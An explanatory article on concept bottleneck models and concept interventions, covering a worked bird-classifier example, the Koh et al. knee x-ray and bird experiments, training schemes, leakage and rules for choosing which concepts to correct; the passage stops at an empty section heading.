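# Concept interventions as a test of concept-based models

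## What it means to correct a concept inside a model

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes its predictions through a layer of human-named properties. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has red plumage, a black face or a crest, then predicts the species from those estimates. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from pixels, and its intermediate numbers aren't labeled as features a birdwatcher could check. Much of the interest in concept-based models comes from medicine. A radiologist may want to know whether a program graded a knee as arthritic because of a bone spur, and to overrule the program if the apparent spur is only a flaw in the x-ray.

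In a concept intervention, someone replaces a concept the model predicted with its true value, and the model recomputes its answer. Users can repair mistakes this way, and evaluators can use it as an experiment to see how the answer changes when one concept changes and everything else stays the same.

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Older image-recognition systems had used the same idea but lost ground to networks that didn't use concepts. The 2020 paper revived it with modern networks and emphasized interventions. A large literature followed, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers.

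A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder g turns the input x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), with one value for each named concept. The task predictor f turns that list into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ), so the whole model is f(g(x)). A hat marks a prediction, so ĉ is the encoder's estimate and c is the true value. Usually g is a large neural network and f is something simple, often a weighted sum, so that a reader can see how much each concept contributes to the label. The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives no information about the input except the concept values.

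Evaluators routinely report such a model's task accuracy, which is how often f(g(x)) gives the right label, and its concept accuracy, which is how often g(x) gives the right concepts. Neither measurement involves changing anything inside the model.

### One correction, worked by hand

Suppose a small CBM has to decide whether a photograph shows a northern cardinal, using three concepts: red plumage, black face and crest. The photograph does show a male cardinal, so the true value of all three is 1, but leaves obscure part of the head. The encoder returns 0.9 for red plumage, 0.2 for black face and 0.3 for crest. The predictor has weights 2, 1 and 2 and a bias of −3, which gives the score

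2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 − 3 = −0.4.

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability, here about 0.40. That is below one half, so the model's answer is "not a cardinal". A birdwatcher now looks at the photograph, makes out the crest, and sets the third value to 1. The other two values stay as the encoder left them, mistakes included, and so do the weights:

2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 − 3 = 1.0.

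The probability rises to about 0.73 and the answer flips to "cardinal". Nobody has retrained anything.

The general rule, in the notation of Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, covers any chosen set S of concepts. The corrected list ĉ^(S) has the entries

ĉᵢ^(S) = cᵢ if concept i is in S, and ĉᵢ otherwise,

and the new prediction is f(ĉ^(S)). With S empty, this is the original model. With every concept in S, it is a full correction. Anything in between is a partial correction, and partial corrections are what a real user would mostly make, since a model can have hundreds of concepts and few people will check them all. For the cardinal, correcting the concepts one after another gives this:

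| Concepts corrected | Score | Probability of "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Crest | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Crest, black face | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| All three | 2.0 | 0.88 |

In most experiments, a simulated expert called the oracle takes the birdwatcher's place and supplies the value the dataset records for the concept. The experimenter also has to decide which concepts go into S. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) lets this choice differ between inputs and sets a budget, which is the maximum number of concepts the expert can correct per example.

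Even setting a concept to its true value can require interpretation. In many CBMs the predictor reads a raw score, the logit, which the logistic function would convert to a probability. A crest probability of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of about −0.85, but a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, which can't be used as an input. For their bird models of this type, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that this is a workaround. Training makes the logit predictive of the concept but does not determine which value should stand for "crest present", so the size of a measured effect depends partly on a convention.

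A user could also edit the photograph to paint a crest on the bird, instead of changing the crest score. Skirzyński and colleagues call this "manipulation" and call correcting a predicted value "confirmation". After manipulation, the encoder processes a new image, so its estimates of other concepts may change too. Correcting the score leaves the image unchanged and so tests only the predictor half of the model.

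### How to read an intervention curve

To draw an intervention curve, the evaluator runs the model on a whole test set with no concepts corrected, then one, then two, and so on, and plots the share of images it labels correctly at each step. Some papers plot the error instead, in which case a good curve falls.

The left end of the curve is plain task accuracy. In a strict bottleneck, the right end is the accuracy of f when it receives a perfect list of concepts. The encoder no longer affects the result at that point, so accuracy there can be high even if the encoder is poor. It depends on how far the listed concepts determine the label and how well f has learned to predict it from them.

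The slope of the curve between its endpoints depends heavily on the order of correction. In the cardinal example, correcting the crest first raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.73, while correcting red plumage first raises it only to 0.45, because the encoder had that concept nearly right. Both orders end at 0.88. On real data, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that an informed choice of concepts can cut task error more than tenfold compared with the usual practice of the time, for the same number of corrections. Two curves are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule for choosing concepts.

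A steep rise in accuracy does not necessarily mean a model is good, though it is easy to read it that way. Suppose one CBM climbs from 60% to 84% as an expert corrects its concepts, and another climbs from 80% to 88%. A black-box baseline, meaning a network that learned to predict the species directly, scores 86% on the same photographs. It has no concepts to correct, so its accuracy is a flat line on the plot. The first CBM had more room to improve because it started lower, and it gains three times as much as the second. But only the second ends up more accurate than the baseline.

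Corrections can improve a CBM and still leave it less accurate than a standard network. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the standard network had a task error of 17.5%, and one version of the CBM, whose two halves they trained separately, had 24.0%. Corrections had to remove 6.5 percentage points of error before that model matched the standard network. Skirzyński and colleagues accordingly distinguish the improvement over the model's own uncorrected accuracy from the gain over a black-box predictor.

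The shape of the curve is also easy to over-read. Verghese and colleagues require that adding a concept to S never raise the expected task loss, but trained models do not always meet this requirement. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a smooth rise on bird images as a demonstration that the models truly use accurate concept information and have minimal leakage. Leakage means information in a concept's representation, beyond the concept's true value, that the predictor uses. The rise is some evidence for this claim, since a predictor that relied heavily on the extra information would often make mistakes when a correction removed it. But it is hardly a demonstration, because the curve is an average. A rise of five points may mean that, in every hundred photographs, the corrections fixed seven predictions and broke two.

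### An effect in the model, not in the world

Causal theory in the tradition of the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. Setting is written do(X = x), which means that someone fixes X from outside, so it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that correcting a concept is a special case of setting a variable. In the cardinal model, the crest score normally depends on the photograph. Once the birdwatcher types in a 1, it no longer does, and any change in the output comes from the crest score alone, whereas experiments in medicine or ecology rarely isolate a cause so cleanly.

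Correcting a concept changes a number inside a program. Koh and colleagues say they intervene on a predicted concept "within the model, not on that concept in reality". Their example is swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it, so making a healthy knee swell would not give the patient arthritis. But a model can use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling estimate can improve its prediction. Similarly, attaching a crest to a sparrow would not make it a cardinal, but setting the model's crest value to 1 might well change its answer to "cardinal".

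De Felice and colleagues call a model causally transparent if a user can understand the causal structure of its decision process, and causally reliable if that structure matches the causal structure of the world. They describe a model that uses two concepts, number and colour, to judge whether a coloured digit is odd or even. This model is transparent but not reliable, because colour has no bearing on parity. If every odd digit in the training images happened to be green, correcting the colour could still improve the model's predictions for as long as the coincidence lasted. So a good intervention curve is no sign that the model has learned what determines the label in the world. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), Rountree, Verma and colleagues train networks specifically to align concepts with outputs. They put the same limit on their results, because they measure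 only the effects of the model's own concepts on its own output.

### Using a score and using the concept it names

In a strict bottleneck, the label depends on the photograph only through the concept scores. Within the model, the scores taken together therefore cause the label by construction, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

Not every concept score necessarily affects the prediction. Rountree and colleagues imagine a bird classifier in which "has red plumage" scores high on every cardinal, but "has crest" drives the prediction. In the worked example, this would mean changing the weights from 2, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 4. The display would still correctly report red plumage, and a reader would naturally take it for a reason for the prediction. An intervention that set the red plumage score to 0 would show that it isn't, because the prediction would stay the same.

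It is harder to establish whether a score that does affect the label works as its name implies. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which CBMs were given lists of "concepts" that consisted of random strings of letters, or of terms from Roman law. The models still classified everyday photographs in 100 categories with more than 85% accuracy. In these models the encoder multiplies a numerical summary of the image by one matrix, and the predictor multiplies the result by another. Multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, so with enough "concepts" in the list the model is just an ordinary linear classifier. The label still depends on the scores, and every one of them may have a real effect on it, although Tapli and colleagues describe such a model as bypassing the bottleneck. But the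 scores don't work as their names imply. Nobody could correct the score for "yeoxs", because no fact about a photograph would make that score correct.

The same gap can be harder to see when the concepts have sensible names. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a study of the standard bird dataset, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) consider a score labelled "curved beak" that tracks cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The predictor is trained on these scores, so it learns to use this one as evidence about the species. If a person inspects the beak and corrects the score, they mean the new value to describe the beak, but the predictor still uses it as if it reflected those other cues.

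Correcting a concept can mislead a model even when its concept accuracy is perfect. Suppose the encoder gives a crest score of about 0.7 for cardinals and about 0.95 for waxwings. Both birds have crests, and any score above 0.5 counts as "crest present", so every crest prediction is correct. But the predictor can learn that a very high crest score means a waxwing. If an expert then sets a cardinal's crest score to 1, the correction is accurate but pushes the model towards predicting a waxwing.

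Concept accuracy therefore cannot replace the intervention test. It shows that a concept can be read out of a model, but the concept may still have no influence on the model's prediction. Koh and colleagues mention the simplest example, a network with separate outputs for the concepts and the label. Its concept predictions may be excellent, but changing them does not affect the label, because no path leads from the concept output to the label output.

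Even when a model's concepts feed into its label prediction, better concept accuracy does not guarantee a stronger response to correction. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) compared two concept-based models on bird photographs with almost the same task accuracy, 68.7% and 68.8%. The model with slightly lower concept accuracy, 90.6% against 91.5%, gained more task accuracy when the researchers supplied true concept values and lost more when they supplied false ones. Each curve comes from a single training run, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers call the result responsiveness, which is consistent with a label that depends more on the concept values, but they do not treat it as a direct measurement of leakage.

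## The first intervention tests, on knee x-rays and bird photographs

Programs asked people about a bird's features to help identify it before concept bottleneck models (CBMs) existed. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010), by Branson, Wah and colleagues, describes a game of twenty questions in which a program combines a photograph with a user's answers to name the species in as few questions as possible. The answers raised accuracy, and the photograph reduced the number of questions. In 2020, Koh and colleagues used such answers within a neural network, where they replaced the network's own estimates of the features. Theirs was the only paper to explicitly test such corrections among the CBM papers reviewed in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), by Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues.

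Koh and colleagues asked whether corrections make a model more accurate, whether the training method matters, and whether high concept accuracy is a good sign that corrections will work. If it were, researchers could use the usual accuracy figures instead of running the intervention test.

### The x-rays and the birds

The x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients, and each x-ray shows one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a measure of severity that radiologists assign. Koh and colleagues merged the two mildest of its five levels, which leaves a scale from 0 to 3.

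Radiologists also graded the ten concepts: bone spurs at four places in the joint, sclerosis (hardened bone) at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides. They use signs like these directly when they assign the grade, so the concepts should largely determine it. The original data had eight more concepts, but each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The models couldn't learn them, and including them made the grade predictions worse.

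Radiologists assessed the spurs and the sclerosis only in people who had reached grade 2 on the original scale, in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. They therefore inferred these "true" concept values from the grade the model has to predict, which probably makes the concepts look somewhat more informative than fresh readings would.

The bird photographs come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 images of 200 species. Crowdworkers marked 312 yes-or-no attributes on the images, with one worker per annotation. They weren't birding experts, and some might call a belly red where others called it rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If the workers had marked black wings on more than half of the crows, every crow was labeled as having black wings. They then dropped any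 attribute present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112.

These are class-level labels, so a female cardinal, which is mostly brown, gets the same plumage label as the male. This matters beyond this one paper because, of 123 papers published on these models since 2020, Skirzyński and colleagues count 72 that use the bird data and only 6 that use the x-rays. The next section covers how class-level labels affect an intervention curve.

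### Three ways to train the two halves

A CBM can learn its encoder g and its predictor f separately, one after the other, or together. Let L_C be the error summed over all concepts, and L_Y the error on the label.

In independent training, the encoder g learns to minimize L_C(g(x), c) and the predictor f learns to minimize L_Y(f(c), y), each summed over the training examples. The predictor trains only on true concept values, but at test time it receives the encoder's estimates.

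In sequential training, the encoder g learns in the same way and then stays fixed. The predictor f then learns from the encoder's output by minimizing L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so it can adapt to patterns in that output, including the encoder's mistakes.

In joint training, both halves learn at once, by minimizing

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c).

λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ gives something like the sequential model. Joint training also lets the encoder distort its concept predictions to help predict the label, and a small λ penalizes this only lightly. Koh and colleagues picked the λ with the best task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The two values aren't comparable, because λ weights squared errors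 on ten concepts for the x-rays and classification losses on 112 concepts for the birds.

For the x-rays, the encoder was a ResNet-18, a standard image network, and the predictor was a small three-layer network. For the birds, the encoder was a larger image network, Inception-v3, and the predictor was a single linear layer.

The main control, called the standard model, has the same architecture as the CBM but learns only from the label. A second control removes the narrow, concept-sized layer to check whether the narrowness itself hurts performance. It performed about the same as the standard model. A third control, the multitask model, learns to predict the concepts as a side task. It trains on the same concept labels as a CBM, so it helps to separate the value of the extra labels from the value of the bottleneck. But its label prediction doesn't depend on its concept predictions, so correcting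 the concepts wouldn't change the label.

| Model | X-ray task error | X-ray concept error | Bird task error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | – | 0.175 | – |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 0.173 | – |
| Multitask | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

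All of these figures are from before any correction. The bird errors are the share of wrong answers. The x-ray errors are root mean square errors, so 0.418 means predictions typically miss the true grade by about 0.4 on the 0-to-3 scale.

On the x-rays, the CBMs do at least as well as the standard model, and the sequential CBM needs only about a quarter of the data to match it. The multitask model comes close to the best CBMs, though, so much of their small advantage may come from learning with concept labels rather than from the bottleneck. On the birds, even the joint CBM, the most accurate of the three, makes about 14% more mistakes than the standard model, so Koh and colleagues are generous in calling the CBMs comparable to it. The multitask model makes the fewest mistakes.

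### How the corrections worked

Correcting an x-ray concept is simple because the predictor takes its value as a plain number, which can be replaced with the radiologist's reading. To choose the order, Koh and colleagues corrected each of the ten concepts individually on validation data and ranked them by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. They used this order for every test x-ray, correcting the top concept first, then the top two, and so on. The ranking doesn't account for overlap, so two concepts that carry much the same information could both rank near the top.

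Intervening was more complicated for the bird photographs. The predictor in the sequential and joint models takes logits as input, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of a concept's training logits to represent "present" and the 5th percentile to represent "absent".

Koh and colleagues call their percentile method ad hoc. How typical a percentile value is of "present" or "absent" depends on how common the concept is. On average, a bird concept is present in about one photograph in ten. If the encoder ranks the photographs correctly, the top tenth of its logits belong to birds that have the concept. The 95th percentile falls in the middle of that group, so it is a typical value for "present". But the cut-off of 10 species in 200 also admits concepts that occur in only about 5% of photographs. For those, the 95th percentile is at the bottom of the range for birds that have the concept,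 so a correction to "present" gives the predictor weak evidence. The 5th percentile is an extreme value for "absent" whenever a concept is rare.

The researchers also corrected the bird concepts in groups. "Solid", "striped" and "multi-colored" are three separate concepts that all describe the pattern of the back, and a person who looks at the back can judge all three at once. The 112 concepts form 28 such groups. They corrected the groups in random order, because they had retrained the bird models on the validation data and had none left to rank the groups with. Many corrections were therefore probably irrelevant to the photograph.

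Correcting the concepts in a better order would have produced a steeper curve. Chauhan and colleagues later reused both datasets and found that even a fixed order learned from validation data beats a random one. Their own method, which chooses the next concept separately for each image, does better still. It favours concepts that the encoder predicts with low confidence and that would change the label most.

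Some photographs don't show the relevant part of the bird, and an expert couldn't correct what isn't visible. In the main text, Koh and colleagues write that they replaced a concept only if it was visible, but in the appendix they write that they set the corrected values of invisible concepts to 0, whatever the species' label. These procedures test different things. When a wing is hidden, the first keeps the encoder's predictions of its colour, while the second sets every wing colour to 0, which is wrong for any bird because every wing has some colour.

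### What the corrections achieved

On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The squared error, which the models were trained to minimize, fell by nearly half.

The three training schemes didn't benefit equally from corrections. The independent model had the lowest error with all ten concepts corrected, although Koh and colleagues report that it did slightly worse than the others without corrections. That initial gap is small on the x-rays, 0.435 against 0.418, and lies within the independent model's variation between training runs. On the birds, the joint model has clearly lower error before correction than the independent and sequential models, which are level.

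The crossover makes sense given what each predictor saw in training. Take an invented case where the grade is 2 if a bone spur is present and 0 if it isn't. The encoder hedges, and returns 0.8 for knees with a spur and 0.2 for knees without. An independent predictor has learned from 1s and 0s, so its rule is

grade = 2 × (spur value).

On the encoder's estimates, it answers 1.6 and 0.4, and is off by 0.4 each time. On corrected values it is exact. A sequential predictor has learned from 0.8s and 0.2s, so its rule stretches them to fit:

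grade = 3.33 × (spur value − 0.2).

This is exact on the estimates. But if a radiologist replaces an estimate with the true value, the prediction becomes 2.67 for a 1 and −0.67 for a 0. The prediction gets worse even though the radiologist agrees with the model's estimate. Real encoders also make outright mistakes, and fixing those helps any predictor, which is presumably why the sequential x-ray model still gained from corrections overall.

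On the bird photographs, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The independent model again gained more than the others. The joint model, which had been the most accurate CBM before any corrections, didn't improve.

### Similar accuracy, different responses

Koh and colleagues ran two further experiments on the x-rays to find out what makes corrections work. In the first, they trained a joint model with λ = 0.01, so that the label counted for far more than the concepts. When they replaced its concept estimates with the true values, its error went up slightly. Its estimates were less accurate than those of the other models, so checking concept accuracy might have given some warning.

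In the second experiment, Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer predictor with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before correction stayed about the same. For the independent and sequential models, concept accuracy could not change, because the encoder learns without any input from the predictor. Yet corrections helped the linear versions less, a difference that accuracy before correction would not have revealed. They found this surprising and did not explain it.

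The limits of a linear predictor may be part of the answer. Suppose the grade is 1 if at least one of two signs is present and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The best linear rule is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, where a and b are the two signs, and it is off by 0.25 in every case. Corrections can't remove this error, because it comes from the predictor. The encoder's mistakes can hide the difference between a linear predictor and a more flexible one, and corrections expose that difference by removing those mistakes. This would explain the results for the independent model, whose predictor never learns from the encoder's output.

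In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) found that when a jointly trained model's linear predictor is too simple for the task, training tends to push the missing information into the concept scores. They measured more leakage in seven of the nine kinds of model they tried. Correcting a concept score then erases leaked information that the predictor relies on.

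The joint bird model is an even clearer case than the linear predictors, although Koh and colleagues don't present it that way. Of the three bird CBMs, it had the lowest task error and the lowest concept error, so anyone choosing by those two numbers would have picked the one model that corrections failed to improve. The researchers suspected that their percentile method was partly responsible, so they trained another joint model, with the same λ, whose predictor reads probabilities instead of logits. Corrections worked better on this model, but its error before correction was 0.224, compared with 0.199 for the original. The percentile method may not be the only cause, because in the experiments of Parisini and colleagues, models that pass on logits also leaked more than models that pass on probabilities, and putting more weight on the concepts reduced their leakage less.

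Koh and colleagues conclude that task and concept accuracy are not enough to determine how well a model will respond to corrections. Both measure how the model behaves on the encoder's own estimates, but a correction gives the predictor a different kind of input. How the predictor handles that input depends on what it learned from and which rules it can represent. They add that a finer measure of concept accuracy might predict more, since an average over all concepts may hide errors on the few that matter most.

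Later results suggest that this explanation is limited. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy. In one pair, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both models had perfect concept and task accuracy to three decimal places, so the averages could hide almost no errors. The models differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With every concept set to its true value, the first was as accurate as a predictor trained on true concepts, and the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The researchers chose these pairs to show that accuracy can mislead, so the results don't show how often it misleads this badly. Outside such contrived settings, Almudévar and colleagues, who still follow the 2020 procedure, also find that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error.

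### What the standard model was not told

After two corrections, the x-ray CBMs had an error of about 0.3, against 0.441 for the standard model. Only about 0.02 of that gap existed before the corrections. The rest came from two readings per knee that the oracle gave the CBM but not the standard model. The comparison shows that a CBM can use such readings without retraining, while a standard network has no obvious place to put them. It doesn't show that a bottleneck is a good way to use them. That would require giving the baseline the same information, as later experiments do with a black box.

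The comparison becomes stranger once all ten concepts are corrected, because the x-ray no longer affects the CBM's answer. A network that takes an image as input is then being compared with a formula that converts radiologists' readings into a radiologists' grade.

Koh and colleagues argue that the result matters in practice. Most of the concept readings came from a single radiologist, while two readers assessed the grade and a third settled any disagreements. Networks like theirs agree with the consensus grade about as well as an individual radiologist does, so one radiologist working with a CBM might do better than either alone. They call this a hint and say that establishing it would take careful human studies. A useful control would be the same radiologist's unaided grade, since someone who can assess ten signs of arthritis can presumably also judge how severe it is. The birds suit the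 method better in this respect, because many people can see that a wing is red without knowing the species.

In one of the paper's experiments, the CBM and the standard model do get the same information at test time, because no one corrects the concepts. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and at test time they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard model got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the CBMs between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and the background is less useful for predicting it. The CBMs did better than the baseline, but the test was designed to produce such an advantage, and the researchers warn that it depends on the concepts and on the kind of change.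 They also didn't report the multitask model's results here, so the gain might come from the concept labels rather than the bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because the oracle that supplies the corrections never misidentifies a feature and gives all birds of a species the same features. People are less reliable. In the trials reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), their corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the final answers.

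## How the choice of concepts and labels changes the result

In the 2020 bird experiments, the oracle corrected concepts in groups, in random order, and gave every bird of a species the same features. Shin, Jo and colleagues varied choices like these in standard CBMs in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Many of the differences they found come from the procedure or the data, and could easily be mistaken for differences between models.

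### Choosing which concept to correct

Suppose an expert has time to correct only a few of a bird's 112 concepts. The rule that decides which ones, and in what order, is the intervention policy. The simplest policy is random order, which Shin and colleagues use as their baseline. An obvious alternative is to start with the concepts about which the encoder is least certain. If ĉᵢ is the predicted probability that concept i is present, its score is

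sᵢ = 1 / |ĉᵢ − 0.5|,

and the expert works down from the highest score. For the half-hidden cardinal, the encoder returned 0.9 for red plumage, 0.2 for black face and 0.3 for crest. The scores are 2.5, 3.3 and 5, so the expert checks the crest first.

Uncertainty takes no account of whether a concept matters for the label. Another rule scores each concept by how much the prediction should change once the expert answers:

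sᵢ = (1 − ĉᵢ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉᵢ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ).

Here ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with concept i set to 0 and to 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Nobody knows the expert's answer in advance, so the formula weights both possible answers by the encoder's estimates of their probabilities. For the cardinal, the scores are about 0.09 for the crest, 0.03 for red plumage and 0.02 for black face. The crest still ranks first, but red plumage now ranks above black face because the predictor gives it twice as much weight as black face.

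Shin and colleagues also test a rule based on each concept's contribution to the outputs, and one based on the expected fall in the label's uncertainty. Finally, they test a rule that ranks concepts by their actual error, |ĉᵢ − cᵢ|. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires the true values that the expert is supposed to supply, but it does very well and so gives an idea of how much the usable rules could improve.

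On the bird photographs, halving the task error took 43 corrections when concepts were corrected in random order and 12 when they were corrected in order of uncertainty. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points with the random order and by more than 16 with the uncertainty order. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs, the expected-change rule did best, but by a smaller margin.

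Even when two models are tested with the same uncertainty rule, their curves may not be fully comparable, because the rule depends on each encoder's own estimates. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, give the example of a bird with white underparts. An ordinary CBM put the probability of "white underparts" at 1.00, but at 0.01 when the researchers blocked out the bird. For the blocked image, the uncertainty rule would correct that concept among the last. A model trained with their own method gave 0.53 for the same blocked image, so the rule would correct the concept among the first. A steeper curve under this rule can therefore mean that the predictor makes better use of corrections, or only that the encoder better identifies its doubtful concepts. Also testing both models with corrections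 in random order would help to separate these explanations.

Rules based on contribution are also unreliable. In the bird experiments, the contribution rule beat random order when the expert corrected single concepts but not when the expert corrected groups. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a similar rule did worse than random order on news articles and restaurant reviews. They did better by approximating the predictor with a few shallow decision trees and correcting combinations of up to three concepts that the trees used together. For example, a linear predictor gave five stars instead of four to a review that praised the food and service but complained about loud music. The trees identified "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned, as a concept to correct, and a single round of corrections fixed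 the rating. The text experiments used a small set of misclassified examples that three PhD students had labeled by hand.

### What a correction costs

The expected-change rule needs more computing than random order. With k concepts and n corrections, Shin and colleagues put its total cost at

τ_g + (2k + 2)τ_f + nτᵢ,

where τ_g is the time to run the encoder, τ_f the time to run the predictor, and τᵢ the time a person needs to correct one concept. For the birds, they measured about 0.03 milliseconds per run of the predictor. With 112 concepts the rule needs 226 runs, which take about 7 milliseconds. A person needs about 0.7 seconds per concept, so the computing hardly matters. At that rate, 12 corrections take about 8 seconds per photograph and 43 take about 30. Random order becomes the better choice only if computing is expensive compared with the expert's time.

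Shin and colleagues obtained the figure of 0.7 seconds by dividing the time a worker spent on a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours, by the number of concepts in the group. An expert who checks one wing colour, then one bill shape, then one leg colour may well take longer than that over each.

This affects how to compare single corrections with group corrections. The bird data have 28 groups, with four concepts each on average. To halve the error, the expert needs this many corrections:

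| Order | Single concepts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 of 112 | 11 of 28 |
| By uncertainty | 12 of 112 | 7 of 28 |

Eleven groups contain about 44 concepts, so grouping makes little difference when the order is random. Seven groups contain about 28 concepts, more than twice the 12 needed when the uncertainty rule picks concepts one at a time. Concepts in a group overlap, so once the expert has confirmed that a wing is black, the other wing colours add little. But the expert can settle a whole group with one look, and seven looks may take less time than twelve. Which procedure takes less work depends on whether the work grows with the number of looks or the number of concept values the expert supplies.

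Correcting concepts in groups is still common, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. Corrections look about four times as effective when the axis counts groups instead of individual concepts, so readers have to check the units.

The experimenter also decides how to divide the expert's time between images. Most tests allow the same number of corrections for each image. Shin and colleagues also tried setting one limit for a whole batch, as a hospital might for a day's scans, and correcting the highest-scoring concepts regardless of which images they were in. This worked at least as well under nearly every rule, probably because many images need no help and a fixed allowance per image wastes corrections on them.

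### Birds, skin and artificial data

When Shin and colleagues corrected every concept, the task error fell to 0% on the birds but stayed at about 29% on SkinCon. SkinCon has 3,230 photographs of skin conditions with concepts marked by medical experts, and the model classifies the conditions as benign or malignant. The researchers used the 22 concepts that appear in at least 50 photographs. Since 87% of the photographs belong to one class, they averaged the error over the two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have a 50% error. The 29% error with every concept correct suggests that the concept set is incomplete and lacks some of the information needed for the diagnosis. Some of the error may also come from combinations of concepts that the single-layer predictor could not represent.

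The training scheme also mattered more on SkinCon. Corrections helped the independently trained model but increased the average error of the sequential and joint models under every selection rule. The researchers tried four values of λ for the joint models, from 0.01 to 5, and none helped. They suspect that the limited concept list and leakage are responsible. Someone who tested a joint CBM only on SkinCon would conclude that correcting concepts is harmful.

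Bird and skin photographs differ in too many ways to show which difference matters, so Shin and colleagues built artificial datasets. Each has 100 classes and 100 yes-or-no concepts, and each class has its own fixed list of concept values. The inputs are random mixtures of these values with noise added. The researchers then changed one property at a time and corrected concepts in order of uncertainty.

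Noise determines how much there is to correct. With moderate noise, two corrections halved the error, and with four times that variance, halving it took 17. With very little noise, the model made almost no mistakes, so its curve was flat. A flat curve can therefore mean either that a model does not use its concepts or that it already predicts them correctly.

Missing concepts limit how much corrections can reduce a model's error. When the researchers removed half of the concepts from the model, about 13% error remained after they corrected all the others, compared with zero when they removed none.

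Corrections are less useful when members of the same class have different concept values, as black and white swans do. The researchers created this variety by flipping some concept values at random, and the error was higher both before and after correction.

The similarity of the classes can reverse the ranking of the selection rules, so a rule that works well on one dataset may be a poor choice for another. When the classes came in sets of ten that differed from each other in only two concepts, the rule based on the expected fall in label uncertainty was the best of the usable rules. When no classes were this similar, it did worse than random order.

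### When nobody can see the concept

Shin and colleagues ran one test in which corrections should have had no effect. They used only bird photographs for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, then intervened as usual. The error rose with each step and ended more than seven times as high as without interventions.

The cause was the convention of entering 0 for every concept that describes a hidden body part. The predictor treats 0 as "absent", not "unknown". A black tern has black wings even when the photograph doesn't show them. The encoder had correctly inferred this from the rest of the bird, and the intervention replaced the correct value with 0.

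The way an expert labels a hidden crest can change the cardinal model's prediction. With all three concepts at 1, the score is 2 and the probability of "cardinal" is 0.88. If the crest is out of view and the expert enters 0 for it, the score drops to 0 and the probability to 0.50, although nobody has learned anything new about the bird.

Shin and colleagues recommend keeping the encoder's estimate when the expert can't see the feature. The sevenfold rise probably overstates the damage in ordinary use, because photographs with no concept errors already have a low task error. Even so, two papers can report different curves for the same model if one sets hidden concepts to zero and the other doesn't.

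### One list of concepts for a whole species

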